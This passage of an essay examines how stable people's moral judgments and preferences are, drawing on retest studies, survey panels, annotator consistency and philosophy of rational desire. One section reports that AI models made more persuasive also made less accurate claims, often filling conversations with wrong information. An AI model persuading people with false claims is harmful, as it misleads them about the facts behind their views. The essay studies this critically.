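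Asking on a third date does not help tell Chloe and Dev apart either. Each gives one answer 70% of the time, so each switches between any two weeks 42% of the time and, after a switch, repeats the new answer half of the time. Dev therefore looks like someone with a fixed view and a high error rate.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and tried to find out why some answers changed. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five, for example by making a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to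 recognise. The analysis covers 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for all three.

The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas. About half of the ratings changed by at least one point, and 14% were reversals, which crossed the midpoint of the scale. The average reversal covered more than three and a half points, so most were not shifts from a weak yes to a weak no.

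Correlations and reversals measure different things. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it would still be perfect if everybody's rating moved one point in the same direction. The organ transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals, at 8%, but its correlation of 0.61 was below average. That can happen when most people give similar ratings, because small changes then alter their order.

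Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong regard their 0.66 as a replication of Helzer and colleagues (2017), who found the same correlation when they asked people twice, at least eight days apart, for yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged six separate correlations. Averaging a person's answers cancels some of the noise, so the single verdicts in the older study may well have persisted less than its correlation suggests.

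Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that most of the reversals were not changes of mind, partly because people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again. The odds of a second change were 3.11 times as high after any movement in the rating and 4.94 times as high after a reversal. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

An odds ratio of 4.94 is compatible with only a minority of people going back, because it compares them with people who had rarely moved at all. Reversals made up 14% of ratings in the first interval and 12% in the second. If we treat 4.94 as a plain odds ratio (it comes from a model with further adjustments), those rates imply that about 32% of the people who had reversed crossed back a week later, while about 9% of the rest reversed. The other 68% of those who had reversed stayed on the new side or retreated to the midpoint. With pure noise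 at a constant rate, half of the people who had reversed would have crossed back, and the odds ratio would have been about 11. This rough estimate allows for a fair number of lasting changes, perhaps a third of the reversals, provided that the first week's answers were no more careless than later ones.

Another possible explanation for the odds ratios is that some people reverse their ratings more often than others, or that some dilemmas produce more reversals. The statistical model allows for both, and neither seems to matter much. If every rating had the same 14% chance of reversing, 40% of participants would never reverse, 40% would reverse once and 20% more than once. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and about 21%, so people differed only a little in how likely they were to reverse. Reversal rates for the six dilemmas ranged from 8% to 20%, and that variation alone would produce an odds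 ratio of only about 1.1.

The model can't account for a particular person finding a particular dilemma a close call. One participant may be torn about the shark and sure about the transplant, and another the other way round. The fourth row of the table describes a situation like this, in which all the changes are real and the odds ratio is about 5.2.

The argument also depends on the premise that changes made for reasons generally last. That is plausible when someone changes her answer because she learned a fact, since she will rarely unlearn it. It is less plausible for a dilemma with serious considerations on both sides. A participant might decide in the second week that five lives outweigh one, and in the third that the one swimmer shouldn't have to die for strangers. She has a reason each time, but her first change of mind lasts only a week. A change made for no reason can also last,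 for example if someone ticks a different box by accident, remembers that answer and repeats it to be consistent.

Scores for open-mindedness and reflectiveness predicted changes weakly or not at all. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants directly whether they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas outside the study. Nearly half said they had done so for at least one dilemma, and 16% of all participants said they had changed their minds as a result. These participants made 19% of the reversals between the first two waves, so they reversed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else.

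This is the strongest evidence in the study against reasoned change, but the questions covered only thinking done outside the survey. Someone who read the shark story more carefully the second time and noticed something she had missed would truthfully have answered no.

### Opinions over several years

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied the logic of three dates to a much longer interval. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed samples of American adults three times over four years, and compared two accounts of how people arrive at their answers:

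*Active updating:* answer now = previous answer + new influences

*Settled dispositions:* answer now = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

On the first account, people update their views and the next answer starts from the changed view, so changes last. On the second, people have settled dispositions and drift back to a baseline. Kiley and Vaisey test the accounts by predicting each person's third answer from a weighted average of the first two, with weight *φ* on the second answer and 1 − *φ* on the first. If dispositions are settled, the first two answers are equally good guides to the baseline, and *φ* is 0.5. If people update and there is no noise, the first answer adds nothing to the prediction once the second is known, and *φ* is 1.

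For most of the 183 survey items, *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 items showed no evidence of updating. A person's answer from two years ago usually predicted her present answer little better than her answer from four years ago did.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those, or 57%, kept the new answer at the third. Kiley and Vaisey expected about 129 to do so if dispositions were settled, and they count the other 18 as evidence of lasting change. The formula above gives 37, because the expected 129 already includes about half of the people who changed for good. By either count, fewer than 2% of the sample changed their minds for good in those two years.

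Lasting change did show up on some subjects. All six items about gay rights showed it, in years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Several other items showed it only among people aged 30 or under. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest *φ*. It was 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in a later panel with one president throughout. The wording stayed the same, but people were judging a different administration, so many of them were in effect answering a new question.

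In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), the same two sociologists applied a different statistical method to the same items, which they divided into 536 three-wave data sets. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these and the active updating model in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

Vaisey and Kiley stress that someone with a settled disposition may change her answer at every interview, as long as the changes don't last. Their method can't distinguish people who guess from people swayed by whatever they heard recently, or from people who have a view and report it badly. All four people in the kidney example would therefore count as settled. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, treats it as an open question whether such answers express durable opinions or are put together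 on the spot. It examines 544 items from ten panels to find out how common each is.

Noise also makes opinions look more settled than they are, since it pulls *φ* towards 0.5 even when some people are updating. Four years may be too short to detect some changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts findings like these with a growing body of research on longer panels, in which attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new baseline as active updating, whatever caused it, even if the person had no good reason to change. This avoids the premise that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong needed, but it means that a high *φ* is not evidence of reflection.

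### Kidney cases over two weeks

More frequent sessions show the noise in more detail. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of fictional kidney patients to 30 people, and then to another 82, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs among dozens of others. The researchers swapped the patients and reordered their features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

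On the three repeated pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, participants in the larger study gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. General inattention can't explain this difference, because someone who isn't reading the screen will be inconsistent on the easy pairs too. The changes weren't accidental selections either, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

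Percentages like these aren't directly comparable with the 14% reversals in the shark study. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time has an instability of 14%, but two of her answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24).

Keswani and colleagues expanded the design. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, up to three days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, life years gained and number of dependents. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, each patient was favoured by two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

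Their measure of response stability is

*RS* = (times the participant chose her usual patient) / (times the pair appeared)

which runs from 0.5 to 1. (The paper's wording describes the opposite fraction, but only the formula fits that range.) Average instability, 1 − *RS*, was between 6% and 20% depending on the pair, and it was lowest where seven features favoured one patient. A useful benchmark is someone who tosses a coin every time. Over six appearances she will score an average instability of only about 34%, since whichever patient she happens to pick more often counts as her usual one. On the hardest pairs, then, participants were well over halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

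Answers were less stable when the pair was difficult for that participant, when she considered more features and when she took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues infer that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people decide.

That inference is too quick, because noise around a fixed view predicts the same association with difficulty. Their measure of difficulty comes from a model that scores each patient and bases the chance of choosing one on the gap between the scores. If the gap is 3, the person picks the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time, and if it is 1, 73% of the time. Random disturbances therefore change close decisions more often than clear ones. Noise can also inflate the measured difficulty. When someone answers erratically, the model gives small weights to the features, which makes the patients' scores nearly equal and every pair look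 hard for her.

The repeated pairs cover only six decisions, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then checked how often each participant's models agreed about new pairs, and split participants at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Group | Number | Repeated answers | Fitted models | What changed over the sessions |
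|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | Stable | Stable | Relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| C2 | 49 | Stable | Unstable | Did the same, but began with more complex models |
| C3 | 55 | Unstable | Stable | Very little; used many features throughout |
| C4 | 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Weights on features moved a great deal |

A median split puts half of the participants in the unstable group however stable people are in general, so the size of these groups doesn't show how common instability is. The strong upward trend in C4 (a correlation of 0.74 with session number) is partly an artifact of its measure of change, which adds up the movement since the first session and so can never fall.

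AI models predicted some groups much better than others. A neural network trained on one participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for C4 than for C1. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable. A model that perfectly captured Chloe's considered view would still mispredict many of her Monday answers, because it is scored against what she ticked.

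But noise of that kind should not get worse with time. If C4 participants had fixed views and a constant error rate, a network trained on their first session would predict the fourth as well as the second. Instead, its errors became more frequent as the number of later comparisons grew. The same happened for networks trained on the third and fourth sessions, though the trend for the network trained on the second fell just short of significance. This is the study's best evidence that something besides constant noise affected the answers, although participants who grew steadily more careless would produce the same pattern.

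Groups C1 and C2 show why Keswani and colleagues think choices alone can't settle such questions. People in these groups relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have learned through practice what they cared about. Either explanation fits the same sequence of choices, but a designer would want to discount the later answers if people were tired and might prefer them if people had learned.

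### People who judge AI outputs

Developers often train AI systems on people's comparisons between two responses, but they rarely ask for the same comparison twice. When they do, people's answers are not much more consistent than their answers to moral dilemmas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases.

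If we treat these as two-way choices, as in the calculation above, the implied error rate is 20%. A model that had learned every participant's underlying preference would then match only 80% of the labels. Ten people and 75 comparisons are too few for a precise figure. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some disagreements may not have been switches from one response to the other.

Choices that participants had marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better." This again filters for confidence, and a model that does well on the clear cases may still do poorly on the close ones.

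Over longer intervals, two ratings can again show that a person's judgments changed, but not whether the change lasted. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54 on a weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The researchers describe the differences as minor rather than systematic, but after inspecting them, they also suggest that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. A more critical annotator should give lower scores fairly consistently, and two ratings can reveal that kind of shift. With a single annotator and no third rating, it remains unclear whether the stricter standard lasted.

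*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking on annotators by showing them some items twice and tying their pay to how often they agree with themselves. It assumes that a committed annotator will rarely disagree with her own earlier label. It finds that this check outperforms comparison with an expert's labels over a wide range of sample sizes.

The assumption is reasonable for easy items, and the 99% figures from the kidney study support it. On close items, a conscientious annotator will sometimes change her answer, and the scheme would treat her as careless. It would also give people a reason to remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Ben would collect the full bonus every time, while an annotator who looked harder the second time and corrected a mistake would lose part of hers.

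## How an unexamined judgment can last

A judgment may last because the person seldom reconsiders it, or because she usually keeps it when she does. Ben ticks the same box every Monday for the first reason, and Ana for the second. Most people fall between them, and a simple model shows how the two reasons combine.

### Rate of reconsideration and chance of change

Suppose a person reconsiders a judgment at random moments, *r* times a month on average, and each time overturns it with probability *p*. She then overturns it at an average rate of *rp* per month, and the chance that it is unchanged after *t* months is

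*P*(unchanged) = exp(−*rpt*)

Two members of a hospital committee might both favour the patient who has waited longer. One is a doctor who thinks about the question ten times a month and has a 1% chance of changing her mind each time. The other is an administrator who thinks about it roughly once every five months and has a 50% chance of changing his mind each time.

| | Doctor | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
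| Reconsiderations per month (*r*) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of change each time (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Judgment unchanged after one month | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Judgment unchanged after a year | 30% | 30% |
| Judgment unchanged after five challenges | 95% | 3% |

The product *rp* is 0.1 for both the doctor and the administrator, so they are equally likely to give the same answer on any later date. Someone who only waits and asks again can estimate *rp*, but not *r* or *p* separately. Challenging each view five times distinguishes them without waiting, because the doctor's view survives with probability 0.99⁵ (about 0.95) and the administrator's with probability 0.5⁵ (about 0.03).

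The administrator's view lasts mostly because he rarely thinks about it. If he still holds it after a month, there is about a 90% chance that he hasn't thought about it once in that time. For the doctor, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

If *r* were measured independently, dividing *rp* by it would give *p*. Measuring *r* would help even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 100 people all give the same answer a month later. If they reconsidered ten times each, they had about 1,000 occasions to change, and any *p* above 0.3% would very probably have produced at least one change. If they reconsidered an average of 0.2 times each, they had about 20 occasions, and a *p* of 3% could easily have gone unnoticed.

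*r* is hard to measure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong came close when they asked participants about their thinking between sessions, but people who reported changing their minds reversed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else. Either their reports were unreliable or response noise hid the changes they reported. A diary might work better, though keeping one would also make participants think more about the question.

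The model assumes that *r* and *p* are constant, although an argument that someone has already answered will probably trouble her less the second time. It also assumes that reconsiderations are independent, and it leaves out response noise and people who change their minds and then change back. Finally, it assumes that a deliberate challenge overturns a judgment as often as ordinary reconsideration does, although a well-chosen challenge may do so more often.

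The administrator's 3% is the figure that depends most on independence. Suppose that half of all administrators like him would switch the first time they thought about the question, and the other half would never switch. About 91% of the group would still hold their view after a month, almost the same as before, but 50% rather than 3% would still hold it after five challenges. After a year, however, about 55% would still hold it, rather than 30%.

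A long delay can therefore show that people differ, but not how. Suppose instead that every administrator would switch the first time they thought about the question, but half of them never think about it. The share who kept their original view would be the same as in the previous case at every date, but after five challenges nobody would still hold it. When changes become rarer over time, the remaining judgments may be sound, but they may equally belong to people who never think about them.

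### Beliefs that nobody disputes

The health truisms in McGuire's experiment are an example of low *r* and high *p*. The students had probably believed them for years, since nobody around them disagreed, but one short attack lowered average agreement by 2.5 points on a 15-point scale.

McGuire also tried to protect the beliefs. Some of his 168 students read two arguments for a belief, and others read a passage that mentioned two arguments against it and refuted them. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated a closely related McGuire experiment with 679 Dutch students. They used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is very important, and waited two to seven days before attacking them.

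| What students read besides the attack | 1961: agreement without attack | 1961: agreement with attack | 2023: agreement before attack | 2023: agreement after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Arguments for the belief | 13.5 | 10.5 | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| Refuted arguments against it | 11.3 | 12.2 if the attack used the same arguments, 9.8 if it used new ones | 12.9 | 11.5 |

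In both experiments, the students who read only supporting arguments agreed most strongly with the beliefs when these had not been attacked, and their agreement fell the furthest after an attack. McGuire thought the supporting arguments did little good because students saw them as stating the obvious. Someone who measured only how strongly students agreed, without attacking the beliefs, would have picked the wrong group as the best protected.

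These results concern strength of belief and don't directly test persistence. McGuire ran the whole experiment in a single two-hour session. Fransen and colleagues exposed every group to the attack, so we can't tell how much agreement would have changed over those days without it. They also invited back only students who had scored at least 10 on both beliefs, and people selected for high scores tend to score a little lower next time even if nothing happens. That could explain part of the fall in every group, but it is less likely to explain why scores fell by only 1.4 points among students who had read refutations and by more than 2 in the other two groups.

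Time did seem to affect how broadly refutations protected beliefs. In two of McGuire's earlier studies, which left two days or a week before the attack, reading refutations also protected beliefs against arguments the students hadn't seen before. It gave no such protection in this study, which left no gap. McGuire suggested that a student who discovers that a truism is open to dispute starts looking for reasons to believe it, and needs time to find them. On this account, an interval strengthens a belief only if something has set the person thinking. McGuire expected the effect to fade later, as the student lost interest in the question.

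This thinking is also rather one-sided, because a student looking for reasons to keep a belief doesn't fairly consider the reasons against it. A high *r* may therefore include a lot of reconsideration that could never have changed her mind.

McGuire warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree with them have more reason to prepare. Ben's view about the kidney may be one of these beliefs, since he could easily guess that some people would choose the other patient. Whether a belief is a truism can also depend on time and place. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on 56 students, none of the beliefs reached the average score of 13 that the researchers required of a truism, and some fell well short. These were different students in a different country, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.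 But wide agreement among one group of students is weak evidence that even another group of students would agree.

### Equally lasting but not equally resistant

Advertising research provides the clearest case of persistence and resistance occurring separately. Advertisers who show an advertisement many times usually vary it, and *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* distinguishes cosmetic from substantive variation. Cosmetic variation changes features unrelated to the product's merits, such as the advertisement's look, while substantive variation changes which of the product's relevant attributes the advertisement describes. In the paper's experiments, cosmetic variation had more effect on people with little motivation to think about the product, and substantive variation had more effect on people with more motivation.

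Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994) found in *Advertising Repetition and Variation Strategies* that varying repeated ads in different ways could produce equally positive attitudes with quite different bases. In a second study, the strategies seemed to produce attitudes that were equally extreme, lasting and confidently held. But how well people resisted a later message arguing against the product depended on which kind of variation they had seen.

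In the model's terms, the groups had similar values of *rp* but different values of *p*. Neither waiting nor asking people how sure they were would have revealed the difference. Some of the people who resisted may have ignored the hostile message, and an attitude to a product is very different from a moral judgment. But the experiment shows that two groups can match on the usual signs of a settled attitude, including persistence, and still respond differently to their first serious opposition.

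Other research suggests that persistence has some value as evidence. Chaiken (1980) compared people who changed their opinion because of what a message said with people who changed it because of who was saying it. People with a stake in the issue were persuaded more by five arguments from someone unlikable than by one argument from someone likable, and the reverse was true of people without a stake. Her results supported the prediction that opinion changes based on content persist longer. So a delay may weed out some opinions that people adopted without much thought.

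How well persistence picks out opinions based on the arguments depends on how common those opinions were to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of them last and 30% of other opinions do. If one opinion in five was based on the arguments at the start, one in three of the lasting opinions will be. That is an improvement, but most lasting opinions still rest on something else.

### Arbitrary starting points

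Inertia can preserve an answer that began almost by accident. In "Coherent Arbitrariness", Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy each of several products, including two wines and a computer keyboard, for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered 57% to 107% more on average than those in the lower half, depending on the product, although the number obviously had nothing to do with the product. Still, nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the lesser one.

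In a further experiment, the experimenters asked some people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise again for 10 cents, and asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Those who heard the higher figure went on to demand more money for a series of noises of different lengths. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, so each person's demands were consistent with one another. But the experimenters' number had set the general level of those demands, and the gap between the groups lasted through the rest of the series.

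The name "coherent arbitrariness" fits this pattern because one person's prices look orderly and consistent, and nothing in them suggests that a different first question would have shifted them all. Ben, likewise, may have favoured waiting time on the first Monday because the form listed it first, and answered consistently with that choice ever since. However, these experiments covered a single session, so they show that an arbitrary answer can shape answers given minutes later, but not whether it would still do so after months.

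Some effects of choosing disappear quickly. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked students to rate features of jobs, such as a 35-minute commute or a private office. The students then chose between two job offers, one with a higher salary and more holiday, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. As they chose, they came to rate the good features of the job they were choosing as better than before, and its bad features as less bad. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" when people form them while deciding like this, instead of recalling what they already wanted.

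A week later, the ratings of 28 students had returned to about their starting levels. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. It lasted in the group that had chosen the higher salary, and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. They conclude that such shifts help people make a difficult decision without committing them to it afterwards.

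On one measure, most of the shift remained after a week. The students also rated, from 0 to 8, how much weight they gave to each aspect of a job. For the aspects on which the chosen job was worse, the average weight fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the time of the choice, and a week later it had recovered only to 4.75. With so few students, this may be chance. The small sample also makes the main result less certain, because a test of 28 people would probably miss a remaining shift in the ratings unless it were fairly large.

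Simon and colleagues stress that these shifts exaggerated the students' existing preferences rather than reversing them. That may explain part of the contrast with the noise experiment, where people had no familiar price to return to. The students also learned that neither job was still available, so they had no reason to keep thinking about their choice. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to people, or when a decision keeps coming up, as when a car owner regrets the purchase at every visit to the petrol station. The second condition applies to Ben, whose question comes up every Monday.

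Memory may also help a choice last. Aldrovandi and Heussen (2011), in *Preference stability and memory*, review evidence that people tend to remember the option they believe they chose as having good features, whether or not it had them. In one study they cite, experimenters led people to think they had made a choice they hadn't, and those people then gave reasons for it.

Aldrovandi and Heussen conclude that memory is too changeable to keep preferences stable. But some of the same evidence suggests that memory can also help a preference persist. If a person remembers her chosen option as better than it was, she is more likely to choose it again, even after thinking it over. She has reconsidered in good faith, but her memories were already slanted towards her first choice. Even a researcher who knew exactly how often she had thought about the question would count this as another time the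 judgment survived.

### Experience as a source of real preferences

The best reply is that every preference has to start somewhere. Perhaps people settle on their preferences gradually, by trying things and finding out what matters to them, and don't begin with a hidden set of true preferences that a careless first answer could misrepresent. On this view, an arbitrary starting point doesn't count against a settled preference, just as it doesn't count against someone's love of the cello that her school happened to have one.

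Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, defend a moderate version of this view. Their example is a man buying his first pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and others light, but doesn't know which is better, because a heavy one might be steadier and a light one easier to steer. He therefore has to construct a preference in the shop. A mother who has already owned a heavy one knows that she wants a light one, because her preference has consolidated through use.

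To study how this happens, Hoeffler and Ariely used unpleasant noises, which no participant would already have preferences about. Their first experiment had 84 students, and the noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points each one earned. One group of students only read descriptions of the noises, and a second group also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one noise was no worse in any respect and earned more points. A fourth made hard choices, in which the noise that earned more points was worse in some other respect. All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises and afterward rated those noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later rated the chosen noise below the alternative.

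Students in most of the groups committed fewer violations over time. Among those who had begun by hearing the noises, the rate fell from 35% of choices to 21%, where random choices would give about 50%. Hoeffler and Ariely argue that facing hard trade-offs helped most, but the planned comparisons of the groups' total violations were not significant. Preferences that were merely drifting could also explain the fall over time, because the last choices came just before the ratings and so would match them more often than earlier choices would.

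The students who had made easy choices expressed the strongest preferences in the later task, and those who had made hard choices expressed the weakest. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the easy choices made the trade-offs seem simpler than they were. McGuire's students were similarly very sure of beliefs they had never had to defend.

In a second experiment, 182 students read about pairs of products, and half of them also chose between the two. Everyone then estimated how important each feature was to the average student and gave a range around the estimate. Hoeffler and Ariely took a narrower range as a sign of a more stable preference. The students who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, but the overall difference was only marginally significant. These students had received no product and learned nothing about how one would work. If the effect is real, making a choice can leave people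 surer of how much a feature matters before they experience the result.

That is a problem for the reply, because Ben's position is much more like this than like the experienced mother's. He ticks a box every week and never meets either patient. If ticking it makes him surer that waiting time matters, his view will become more settled even though he has learned nothing.

Even experience can mislead people about what they prefer. Aldrovandi and Heussen describe a trial in which doctors left the instrument in place for about two minutes longer than necessary at the end of some patients' colonoscopies. The extra minutes were uncomfortable but less painful than the ones before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less painful than the other patients did, and were more likely to follow advice to return for screening. The preference they formed from experience was probably good for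 their health, but it depended on remembering a longer unpleasant procedure as a milder one.

A better test of consolidation would give people different arbitrary starting points and then the same experience. Their answers should move closer together if they are learning what they like, and stay apart if they are only getting used to their first answers. The answers stayed apart in the noise experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, although a few minutes of noise may be too little experience to judge by.

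Even a lasting gap in tastes would not refute the reply. Two people who came to love different instruments by accident don't need to converge, and after twenty years each has good reason to regard the preference as her own. The reply is weaker for judgments about what other people should receive. If Ben favours one patient because of the order of the items on a form, having judged this way for years gives him no better justification to offer the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

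### A month after talking to an AI model

Language models can now change people's views at scale, so it matters whether the changes last and what they are based on. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion by AI models with nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, participants gave their views again a month later, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

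When the researchers used training and instructions that made models more persuasive, the models' factual claims also tended to become less accurate. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with information, much of which turned out to be wrong.

Suppose someone comes to support a policy because of a false statistic she heard in a conversation, and she never checks it. If she still supports the policy a month later, her new view has persisted, but she might give it up as soon as she learned the true figure. Like the administrator, she has a low *r* and a high *p*. Another person might be rightly persuaded by a sound argument and then forget it. His new view hasn't persisted, but nothing he learned counted against it.

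The 36% to 42% is also a group average. Most people may have kept part of the change, or a minority may have kept all of it while the rest went back to their earlier views. Even a breakdown by person would not show how many of the lasting changes depended on false claims. To find out, researchers would have to tell people which claims were false and then ask for their views again.

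## Judgments that survive argument because the argument has no effect

Five challenges are enough to distinguish the doctor on the hospital committee from the administrator, whose view lasts only because he seldom thinks about it. They don't distinguish her from a third member, a surgeon who opens every argument his colleagues send him and dismisses each one by the second paragraph. If he is as likely as the doctor to change his mind at each challenge, his view will survive all five as often as hers does. But he keeps his view through entrenchment, whereas she keeps hers because she weighs the arguments and finds them weak.

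Waiting to see whether a judgment lasts doesn't reveal the administrator's inertia or the surgeon's entrenchment. Arguing with them reveals the inertia but not the entrenchment. An argument can change a person's judgment only if they notice it, understand it, give it some weight and let that weight affect their verdict. Ana does all of this and still keeps her view, while the surgeon stops before completing these steps.

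### Desires that the facts do not move

Brandt's test asks whether a desire survives repeated exposure to the facts. A deeply conditioned desire can pass because the facts have no effect on it. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt admitting that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational."

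Sennett thinks Brandt should have been more troubled. His examples are a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. Both desires persist after exposure to the facts, so both are rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett calls it speculation at best to reply that these men don't fully appreciate the facts. He is right if the only evidence for that reply is that their desires haven't changed, because anyone could explain away an unwelcome result the same way.

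The trouble comes partly from how Brandt decides which facts are relevant. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the person as going over every item of information that stands to have a specific effect on his desires. Adrian Piper, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, points out that this makes relevance depend entirely on effect. Suppose I want to drink myself into oblivion, and medical articles about what alcohol does to the liver have no effect on that desire. The articles count as irrelevant, so nobody can accuse me of ignoring relevant information. A desire that no information affects passes Brandt's test automatically.

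In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper quotes Brandt as insisting that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that "would" still refers to a merely conceivable course of events. She concludes that Brandt's test distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. It may not do even that, since the desire for alcoholic oblivion can pass the test.

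Sennett suggests dividing desires into three classes instead of two. Brandt's treatment would change irrational desires, could create or strengthen rational ones, and has no effect on non-rational ones. This division at least avoids calling a desire rational merely because the treatment doesn't change it. But the non-rational class would still contain both the alcoholic's craving and a cellist's love of her instrument. The alcoholic has plenty of reasons to stop drinking, and may say so himself, while no fact about cellos gives the cellist a reason to stop loving hers.

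A desire's origin doesn't distinguish these cases either. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work. He wishes he wanted to work, so he conditions himself until he wants to work. Most people would probably accept the new desire as his own, even though conditioning produced it and might make it as hard to dislodge as the alcoholic's.

Sennett also asks why Brandt never compares people. If the same facts weaken the same desire in nearly everyone else, that seems to be some evidence about the one person whose desire they don't weaken. The evidence is weak, though, because she may have weighed those facts years ago or have an unusual but good reason for what she wants.

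### Preferences that fit the available options

Some preferences survive reflection because the person's circumstances have already changed what he cares about. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the best-known example, the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose a man on dialysis learns that he is too frail for a kidney transplant, and a year later says he wouldn't want one anyway. If he says this because he has come to believe, falsely, that most transplants fail within months, accurate figures would correct him, and his preference would not be stable under reflection. But he may know the figures and have come to care less about travelling and eating what he likes, which dialysis makes difficult. Facts can't correct that change. If an interviewer lays out all the advantages of a transplant, he will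 consider each one and calmly repeat that he is happy as he is.

A person whose lack of options helped form his priorities is not entrenched in the sense used here, because he does weigh the advantages. But he weighs them according to those priorities, so challenging his judgment will not reveal the influence of his circumstances, even if he responds in good faith.

This needn't be a defect. People often adapt to their options, and may come to love the food they grew up with or the career that suited their talents. Giving up a hopeless wish can also be sensible. On one defence of adaptive preferences, the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad, so if the man on dialysis considers his preference and endorses it, he has as much reason to act on it as on any other.

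The kind of reflection that endorsement requires is hard to specify. A person can reflectively endorse almost anything, including preferences that contradict one another. Requiring full information about every alternative would bring back the problems Sobel and Rosati raised. And when the man asks whether his preference is good, he will judge it by the same priorities that adapted to his circumstances.

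Changing his options may reveal more than arguing with him further. Suppose a new technique makes the operation safe for him, and he immediately asks for it. Then his preference for staying on dialysis depended on having no alternative. It may have served him well while he had none, but it wasn't evidence that he would turn down a kidney. If he declines the operation, his priorities may really have changed, or he may need longer to get used to the idea.

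### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Reflection can also change people's answers without removing an influence that they would disown. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. ("Persist" in their title means that the biases remained after reflection. Nobody answered the same question again at a later date.)

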